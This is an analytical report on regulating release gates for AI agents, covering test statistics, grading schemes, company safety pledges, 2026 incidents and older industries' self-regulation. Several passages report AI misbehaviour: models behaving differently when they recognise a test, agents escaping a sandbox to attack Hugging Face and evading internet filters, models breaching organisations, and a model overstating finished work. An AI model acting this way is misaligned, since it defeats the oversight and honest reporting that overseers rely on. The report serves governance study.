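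Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One has 165 research and reasoning tasks, and the other simulates customer service at an airline. Over that period, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research and reasoning tasks.

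Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run under the same conditions. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. The most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

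These results weaken the argument that lawmakers should wait because better models will soon make gates unnecessary, but they don't yet give lawmakers a test to adopt. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Every agent's accuracy improved on this subset. A law that required a pass on the original benchmark would have penalised agents for correct answers. Readers also found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier version of the paper. Errors like these are a reason to keep the details of a test out of the statute.

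The scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Rabanser and colleagues used one version of this software per benchmark and acknowledge that another could give qualitatively different results. Two assessors would be unlikely to agree unless both tested the payments company's actual agent and tools.

### What a pass mark proves

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes numerical pass marks for agents that help release software. An agent that only gives advice may start proposing actions for approval once it has been right in 85% of 30 decisions. It may act alone within narrow limits once people have agreed with 90% of 50 actions. It may act alone more generally, with a kill switch and continuous audit, after 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no policy violations. The second step resembles the maintenance agent's promotion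 to tier 3, and the third resembles its promotion to tier 4.

The authors don't derive these numbers. Their case study lasted eight weeks and ended before the final promotion, and they describe its results as anonymised or simulated.

A test samples only some of what an agent will do, so its true success rate could be higher or lower than the observed one. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The standard Wilson formula gives these ranges for an agent that only just passes:

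| Promotion | Lowest passing result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| From advising to proposing actions | 26 of 30 | 70% to 95% |
| From proposing to acting within limits | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| From acting within limits to acting generally | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |

An agent that succeeds 95 times in 100 might therefore have a true failure rate from 2% to 11%. The second result has another weakness, because it measures how often people agreed with the agent. If the engineers approve everything without looking, the agent will score 100%.

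Two assessors can also disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose the agent's true success rate is exactly 95%, and it needs at least 95 successes in 100 deployments to pass. It will pass about 62% of tests and fail the other 38%. If two assessors each run the test, one will pass the agent and the other will fail it about 47% of the time. A court would struggle to justify a fine on that basis. Disagreement becomes rarer as the agent's true rate moves away from the mark, so the test can separate very good agents from poor ones but not from those near the mark.

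The requirement of no violations sounds stricter, but 100 clean runs can't show that violations are rare. If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that breaks a rule in 3% of runs would still complete 100 runs without a violation about 5% of the time. A clean result over 100 runs therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only violation rates above about 3%. At that rate, a maintenance agent that made 20 changes a day would break a rule about four times a week.

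The number of clean runs needed to rule out a violation rate of p or higher is roughly

n ≈ 3 / p

Showing that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single violation raises the second figure to about 47,000. At 20 changes a day, 30,000 runs would take the maintenance agent four years, and its developer would probably replace the underlying model long before then.

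This arithmetic is a problem for any gate that depends on measuring rare failures, whoever sets it. A payments company that promotes its agent after 95 successes in 100 knows no more about the agent than a regulator with the same results. But the company can watch the agent after promotion and reverse its decision the same day, so its test can be less conclusive.

### Runs that are not independent

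Even these calculations are optimistic, because they assume that test runs are independent of one another and representative of the agent's real work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states the same assumption about test cases in its method for approving agents. Both parts of the assumption are hard to satisfy with agents.

Every run uses the same model, so one flaw can cause many failures. Suppose the maintenance agent makes 100 repairs during ten outages, and the repairs within each outage succeed or fail together. The company then has closer to ten observations than 100, and ten clean observations are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks makes the problem worse, because a mistake in the notes can affect every later run.

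Representative cases are also hard to find. An agent's performance on a hundred quiet weekdays in October reveals little about how it will perform in the busiest hour of December. Attackers also look for the input most likely to make the agent fail, whereas a random sample contains mostly ordinary inputs.

Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, test the agent together with its human reviewers. They look for the cheapest rule for deciding which of the agent's answers a person should check, then freeze that rule and test it on held-back cases. In their example, 16 systems answered questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan, across 750 cases.

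Two of the systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time working alone. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. A pass mark for the agent alone would have treated them as almost identical, although the first required about a third more review. This supports leaving part of the gate to the deployer, which knows how many reviewers it has and what they can catch. A standards body could still specify the method, including a ban on using the final test cases to tune the system.

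### Deploy, block or ask a person

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) handles uncertain results by comparing the whole confidence interval with the pass mark. If the interval lies at or above the mark, the agent passes and the release goes ahead. If it lies entirely below, the agent fails and the release stops. If it straddles the mark, the result is inconclusive and a person reviews the case.

Suppose the pass mark is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the confidence interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes the pass mark, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs. After 200 runs, the lower end of the interval rises just above 85%, and the agent passes.

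Applying this method to the 95% mark that Baqar and colleagues set for 100 deployments changes the meaning of the results:

| Successes in 100 | Result under the original mark | Result under the three-way gate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or fewer | Fail | Fail |
| 91 to 94 | Fail | Inconclusive |
| 95 to 99 | Pass | Inconclusive |
| 100 | Pass | Pass |

The three-way gate makes it less likely that two assessors will give the same agent opposite verdicts, but it does so by giving most good agents no verdict. A company can manage this internally, because the head of operations can order more tests or promote the agent on a few servers. A law would have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the agent may proceed, a company has a reason to run as few tests as possible, since a small sample rarely proves failure. If the agent is blocked, a firm that can't afford hundreds of runs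 may never get to promote a good agent.

The cost of 30,000 runs could vary widely. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would put the total at $150,000 to $450,000. But his own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each, which would put the total at about $900. Cost may therefore matter less than whether cheap simulated runs match conditions on the company's servers.

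Assessors can also save runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping when it is strong enough. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 109 to detect a fall in an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. With early stopping, the test needs an average of 52 runs if the rate has not fallen and 34 if it has. Early stopping helps most when an agent is clearly good or clearly bad, and least when it is near the pass mark.

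### Ratings that depend on the threshold

An assessor can also examine an agent's safeguards without running the agent. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates a released version of an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". The rating covers 40 capabilities, such as whether a run has a time limit and whether consequential actions wait for approval. Assessors rate each capability from 0 to 3 and separately record the strength of the evidence, which ranges from documentation to independent testing. Some capabilities must also meet a minimum rating.

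The researchers applied the scheme to 30 public agents written in Python. Three language-model judges rated each agent's capabilities from its code and documentation. Since nobody ran the agents for these ratings, none could receive more than two stripes. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 had no definite level because the judges had not seen files they needed.

Naik and colleagues then recalculated the levels under different rules:

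| Change to the rules | Agents whose level changed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Lower the minimum safety rating from 2 to 1 | 13 |
| Raise the minimum rating for basic capabilities from 1 to 2 | 9 |
| Let agents pass when the judges could not assess a required capability | 11 |
| Vary the scoring weights and the credit for evidence, in 2,000 random combinations | At most 1 |

The minimum ratings mattered a great deal and the weights hardly at all. Naik and colleagues had chosen the minimum ratings by their own judgement, without outside experts or data on harm, and had changed the rule for missing evidence after seeing earlier results. They disclose all this and rule out using the levels to accept an agent for deployment or to show legal compliance.

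A second panel of judges, given the same files as the first, reached the same levels for 27 of 30 agents. In a separate comparison, where most of the judges' files had changed too, the levels matched for only 11 of 22 agents, no better than chance. An assessor who reads one part of the maintenance agent's code might therefore fail it while a colleague who reads another part passes it.

The judges' agreement also varied by safeguard. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement that an agent falls short, agreement was 0.88 on whether the agent runs generated code in isolation and 0.82 on whether it controls consequential actions. It was only 0.42 on whether the agent keeps untrusted text separate from its instructions, and 0.25 on whether it reports its failures. These figures may overstate agreement, because all the judges came from one family of models and the study had no human raters.

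High agreement between graders can be misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of two graders who agree on 90 of 100 cases. If each passes 90% of the cases, they would agree on 82 by chance. Two graders who pass every case would agree on all of them without detecting any failures.

A standards body could solve part of this problem by listing the files that every assessor must read and defining each safeguard more precisely. It would have more trouble justifying a minimum safety rating of 2 instead of 1, because that is a political choice about risk. Supporters of legal gates can reasonably argue that someone accountable to the public should make that choice.

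### Agents that recognise a test

All these methods assume that an agent behaves the same in a test as in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The models were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots.

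Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examined covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The study found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Both papers studied models from 2025, so they don't establish how strong the effect is in today's models.

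The maintenance agent's most obvious clue that it was being tested would be a staging environment with invented merchants and no real traffic. The company could make the test more realistic by showing the agent live data and recording what it would have done, without letting it change anything. But that would not show how the agent responds to the consequences of its own actions. Even 30,000 clean runs in an environment the agent recognises may reveal little about what it does elsewhere.

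This weakens the case for any certificate that relies only on tests before deployment and strengthens the case for monitoring afterwards, which a company could adopt voluntarily or a law could require. Failed tests remain just as informative, because if an agent breaks a rule when it may suspect it is being watched, the assessor has good reason to expect the same or worse in production.

### Certifying a failure rate

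Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, are more optimistic about legal pass marks. They observe that the main AI laws and frameworks require acceptable risk without giving a number or a way to verify it. They propose a two-stage certificate modeled on aviation. First, a public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Then an assessor uses statistical tools to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate and compares it with the authority's number.

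As in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, a public authority makes the political decision and others do the technical work. Anyone who doubts the assessor's result can repeat the test against the same threshold. The assessor doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a developer could not cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse a test.

The main tool, RoMA, was designed for neural networks that sort inputs into categories. The assessor makes many small random changes to an input, such as a camera image. For each version, the tool records how confident the network is in its most likely wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these confidence scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would become dangerously confident. A second tool averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error.

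The assessor can fit a curve to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in the sample, so the method doesn't need all 30,000 runs. In tests on small aircraft-collision networks, for which researchers could calculate the exact answer, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of it. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

The method depends on the numbers following a bell curve, at least after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the numbers don't always follow one, for example when language models receive text with random typing errors. They also exclude deliberate attacks.

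Extending the method to agents would be harder still. An image classifier gives one answer from a fixed list, but the maintenance agent takes a series of actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. There is no agreed way to describe the full range of those situations, so an authority could not easily write the conditions into a certificate. The margin of error is also a problem for rare failures. The second tool uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is a very cautious formula. By that formula alone, an assessor would need about 150 million inputs to reduce the margin to 1 in 10,000.

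Levy and Perl's division of work could be useful even before their tools suit agents. A legislature could tell a regulator to set an acceptable rate for lost payments, and standards bodies could work on how to measure it. Their paper therefore supports a law that sets goals, but it doesn't show that an assessor could certify the maintenance agent today.

### What an inspector can check now

Some requirements depend very little on how the agent behaves. If the agent's credentials don't let it change permissions, it doesn't matter how often it tries. An inspector can test the credentials directly, and a second inspector should get the same result.

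| Requirement | What the inspector could do |
|---|---|
| Rollback | Make a change on a copy of the system, reverse it, time the process and compare the payment records before and after |
| Logs | Choose changes from the servers' own records and look for each one in the agent's log |
| Permissions | Use the agent's credentials to try something forbidden |
| Stop control | Trigger it halfway through a repair and check that the server is left in a safe state |
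| Named owner | Telephone that person and confirm that they have the authority to stop the agent |
| Working gate | Submit a release that the reviewer has rejected and see whether it reaches production |

The last check matters because, as Jarmak points out, a system can record a rejection and still let the work proceed. The company's own records may also overstate the agent's success. Jarmak reports a study in which one model submitted finished work in every trial, but an outside test found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them. Inspectors should therefore look at the servers and payment records rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did.

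Lawmakers could make these checks compulsory without waiting for better behavioural tests. They would need to specify details, such as the time allowed for a rollback, and require new checks whenever the company changed the agent's tools or credentials. The results support a narrow legal gate, close to what Europe's financial rules already require. Writing the drills would be a manageable first task for standards bodies.

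A law could also use behavioural tests, but they are a safer basis for blocking an agent than for approving one. Showing that an agent falls short of a standard often takes far fewer runs than showing that it meets the standard. If the maintenance agent succeeds in only 16 of 20 independent runs, the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies below 95%. A regulator could reasonably block it on that evidence, but even 20 successes in 20 runs would not establish that it meets the 95% standard.

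For agents that don't clearly fail, the law could set no pass mark and only require the company to report its test results. The report would state the number of runs, the failures, the test conditions and the range of uncertainty. Regulators could then compare those results with what happened after deployment and learn which tests predict harm. Until they have that evidence, supporters of voluntary gates have the better argument about numerical pass marks.

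The checks an inspector can make today offer less protection when an agent's actions can't be undone. A rollback drill doesn't help if the agent sends money to a criminal who withdraws it within minutes. A strict payment limit would cap the loss, and an inspector could test it. For payments above the limit, the law could require a person to approve each one, and the inspector could check the approval log for the reflexive acceptance that Hsu and colleagues describe.

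## Whether organisations keep gates that nobody requires

Until a law, a bank or an insurer requires checks like these, merchants depend on the payments company to keep a gate it could waive. Few deployers publish anything about their gates, so most evidence on whether such promises last comes from AI developers, which have made them publicly since 2023.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and publicly reporting their capabilities. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024.

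Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

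The companies' average score on the commitments was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks the commitments named. Companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and 11 scored zero.

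These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some scores are also too high, because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, which raised their totals by as much as 13 points. Wang and colleagues also can't tell how much of this the companies would have done without the commitments.

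Some of the commitments, such as the agreement to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", were too vague to break. A promise to let a particular institute test a model before release is easier to check. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that leading developers made such a promise to the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept it. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether the institute had been given access beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a similar agreement with the US institute in August 2024, but the announcement mentioned no consequences for a company that ignored the test results.

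### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a much firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities and listed the safeguards each one required. If a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

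Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

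The company still promises to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Its remaining promises to delay a model depend on what its rivals are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and no rival will have one soon | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
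| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Under the policy, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. The bar for a "highly capable" model is also very high. Either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must be running at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research.

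Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge also allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI described a similar clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, where it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly.

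Clauses like these are understandable for one company but weaken the industry's promises as a whole. Suppose four payments companies each promise to keep their agents at tier 2 until they pass a rollback test, unless a competitor promotes its agents first. If one promotes an untested agent, the other three are free to do the same. The least careful company then sets the standard for all of them, which Anthropic says it fears.

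Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit that it won't pause alone than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also note Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they warn that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

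The timing shows that a threshold gives little protection when the company can move it. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, so anyone who had relied on the old one lost it just as it began to matter. There is no evidence that Anthropic made the change because a model was approaching the threshold, and its published reasons are different.

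Karnofsky, who argued in 2024 that companies should publish rough commitments and revise them often, led the work on the new policy. Anthropic has published nine versions in less than three years. Some revisions made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, for instance, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports. Other revisions relaxed the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The company deserves credit for disclosing the lapse, and its reason for the longer interval may be sound. But its breaches will rarely last long if it can change a rule after missing it.

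### What companies stopped in 2026

The best evidence for voluntary gates comes from the months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, when both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped work they could have continued.

| Announced or reported | What the company stopped | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
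| 31 August | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| 25 September | OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had evaded internet restrictions during training |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had done badly in internal safety tests |

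Anthropic described its halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the September pause to an agent that got past a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, the first three stoppages in the table followed an incident. Companies can therefore react quickly, but a gate is supposed to work before anything goes wrong.

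By contrast, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had access, after finding that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals continued to release theirs, which is what supporters of voluntary gates say a responsible company will do. This counts against the idea that competition makes it impossible for one developer to hold back.

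OpenAI's pauses don't show that a company would hold back for long. The August pause was short, and OpenAI still had a leading product during the September one because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. It said it would end the September pause when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and only OpenAI would judge whether it had them. Anthropic's argument in February was about a longer pause, which could make a company lose its place among the leaders, and nothing in 2026 tested that.

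Outsiders also hear more about gates that companies enforce than about gates they waive, because a company has good reasons to announce that it paused for safety and none to announce that a manager overruled a failed test. The four stoppages therefore don't show how often voluntary gates work.

These decisions were also made under some legal pressure. California's SB 53 already required large developers to follow their published frameworks, and Congress was considering bills that would let officials halt a model. OpenAI may have acted out of caution, to avoid stricter laws, or both.

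### Agents that escaped before release

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined what OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was probably to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

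Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches dated back to April and happened because staff set up the tests incorrectly. One model published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Agents also reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

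The Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's three breaches and one agent's evasion of its internet restrictions all happened during tests or training, so a gate just before release would have come too late to prevent them. Most of the schemes for grading agents would also have missed these cases, because they place sandboxed agents at the lowest level and require the least evidence for them, on the assumption that such agents can't reach anything important.

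A gate before the test could have helped. An engineer would try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and the test would not start if the connection succeeded. That check would probably have caught at least some of Anthropic's misconfigured tests. It is less likely to stop an agent that keeps searching for a way out, so the company would also need to monitor the test and be able to end it immediately. The payments company faces a smaller version of this problem if the password in its rehearsal system also works on the live servers.

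Keeping existing promises might not have prevented the incidents either. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new policy removed references to cyber operations, which the old one listed as an ability under assessment but without a formal threshold. The current thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe, and automated research, so Anthropic could have kept every promise tied to them and still broken into three organisations.

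### What ordinary deployers do

Companies that deploy agents are often more cautious than one might expect from the arguments over frontier models. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in use or on trial (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Some of these teams may since have given their agents more freedom.

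About 68% of the surveyed systems took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows that people had laid out in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team kept the agent in a sandbox and automatically checked its work before anything reached production.

Two of the teams had agents much like the maintenance agent. One, roughly tier 1, could read information about live systems and write bug reports, but could not change anything. The other, roughly tier 2, recommended repairs, which engineers then carried out. Other teams gave an agent only the permissions of the person using it, or made it work through a software layer that hid the details of the production system.

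Teams restricted their agents mainly because the agents were unreliable. When 29 respondents ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance, which includes reliability, first. Compliance and user trust came first for 17%, and transparency and governance for 3% (one person). Respondents were ranking difficulty rather than importance, so some may have ranked governance low because they found it easy or left it to another department.

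This supports the voluntary position, because most of these teams limited their agents for their own practical reasons. But some restrictions came from security and compliance rules that already applied to the systems the agents connected to. Many participants also came from the researchers' professional networks, and careless teams were probably less willing to give interviews.

Keeping an agent at a low tier is also different from having a gate. Three-quarters of the teams interviewed had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback, trials comparing two versions, and monitoring after release. Such a team knows that its agent isn't ready for more freedom but hasn't decided what evidence would show that it is. If a new model makes fewer obvious mistakes, the team's main reason for caution will weaken, and there may be no test to take its place.

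The companies that supply agents publish little that would help a deployer decide. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched public documents for information about 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025:

| What the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
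| A safety document about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Published scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of these came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The researchers did not test the agents, and a supplier may have run thorough tests without publishing the results. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but fewer than a quarter replied and only four sent substantive comments.

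Tests of the underlying model can't replace tests of the agent, so it isn't enough for a supplier to answer that the developer has already tested the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are when they run as chatbots.

Information about stop controls matters most to the payments company. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four agents that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the payments company built its maintenance agent on one of these platforms, it would have to shut down its other agents to halt a bad repair.

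Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their findings more directly support a duty to publish test results than a gate, since a supplier bound only by that duty could publish poor results and still sell the agent.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Older industries have longer records of voluntary safety programmes. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that the main US trade association made a condition of membership in 1988. For more than a decade, members did not need an outsider to certify that they followed the codes.

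*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical companies, using toxic emissions data that US law required plants to report. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants whose owners had not joined.

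The same two researchers found that membership did appear to reduce accidents. One likely explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, members kept the part of the promise that also protected them.

The US nuclear industry had more success. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how teams that included staff from other operators inspected and graded each plant. INPO revealed the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The grades also affected each plant's insurance premiums.

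Every company that ran a nuclear plant had a strong reason to care about the worst plant in the country, because another serious accident could have turned the public against all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also shut a plant down. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

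Emergency shutdowns became much less common during INPO's first decade, but the commission tightened its own rules in the same period, so we can't attribute the whole drop to INPO. Still, INPO and the commission both missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor lid.

The two programmes differed in several ways that matter for AI. INPO sent inspectors, while chemical companies assessed themselves. A bad grade from INPO cost money and embarrassed the chief executive, but a chemical company could fall behind on the codes with little risk of losing its membership. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, whereas the regulators of US chemical companies did not enforce the Responsible Care codes.

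AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few of them, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. But they have no inspection body backed by a regulator. The White House accord calls for outside evaluators but sets no penalty for a bad report. Other governments are not much further ahead. In a review of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that fewer than 30% have fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment, or for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

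The payments company is more like a chemical company. It is one of thousands of organisations deploying agents, no inspector visits it, and a failure at a rival would probably bring it new customers. If it behaves as the chemical companies did, it will keep testing for lost payments long after it has stopped testing whether the maintenance agent could enter somebody else's system by mistake.

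## What software change control shows about who should approve a release

A company with no gate for AI agents usually has one for its own software, called change control. This is the procedure for reviewing, approving, recording and, if necessary, reversing changes to live systems. Companies have argued for decades about who should approve these changes, and they have more evidence on that question than anyone yet has for agents.

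### From request to record

Suppose the payments company wants its servers to cancel a payment after waiting five seconds for a bank's reply, instead of ten. A full change control procedure has eight steps.

| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Request | An engineer writes down what will change, why, and on which servers |
| Impact analysis | The team checks what depends on the setting and finds that one bank often takes seven seconds to reply |
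| Test | The team tries the new setting on a copy of the system, with slow replies as well as fast ones |
| Approval | Someone other than the engineer accepts or refuses the change |
| Staged release | The company changes one server, then a tenth of them, then the rest |
| Monitoring | Software compares cancelled payments on the changed and unchanged servers |
| Rollback | If cancellations rise, the company restores the ten-second wait |
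| Record | The company keeps the request, the test results, the approver's name and the outcome |

An approver who doesn't know about the slow bank can't judge the change, so the approval is only as good as the impact analysis and the test. The staged release and the rollback limit the damage if the approver gets it wrong.

Few companies put every change through all eight steps. The Information Technology Infrastructure Library (ITIL), a widely used set of voluntary practices for running computer services, distinguishes three types of change. A standard change is familiar and low-risk, such as restarting a stuck logging program, so someone approves the procedure once and staff then follow it without asking again. A normal change, such as the new waiting time, needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change can't wait, so the company shortens the review and completes the paperwork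 afterwards.

At tier 2, an engineer reviews each of the maintenance agent's repairs, so each one is a normal change. Promoting the agent to tier 3 turns a list of repairs into standard changes. One approval then covers thousands of repairs that nobody will review beforehand, so the promotion deserves far more scrutiny than any single repair.

Standard changes are safe partly because staff carry them out the same way each time, but Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often vary the order of their steps. The payments company could therefore write each repair as a fixed script and let the agent decide only when to run it.

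Federal agencies in the United States have less choice about whether to have a procedure. Under NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of controls behind its planned agent overlays, an agency must analyse the impact of changes to every system and restrict who can make them. For all but the least sensitive systems, it must also review proposed changes, approve or reject them with security and privacy in mind, test them, keep records and retain earlier configurations for rollback. Private companies can ignore the catalogue unless a contract requires them to follow it. Federal agencies still decide which changes need approval, who sits on the body that oversees changes and how often it meets.

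### The research on approval boards

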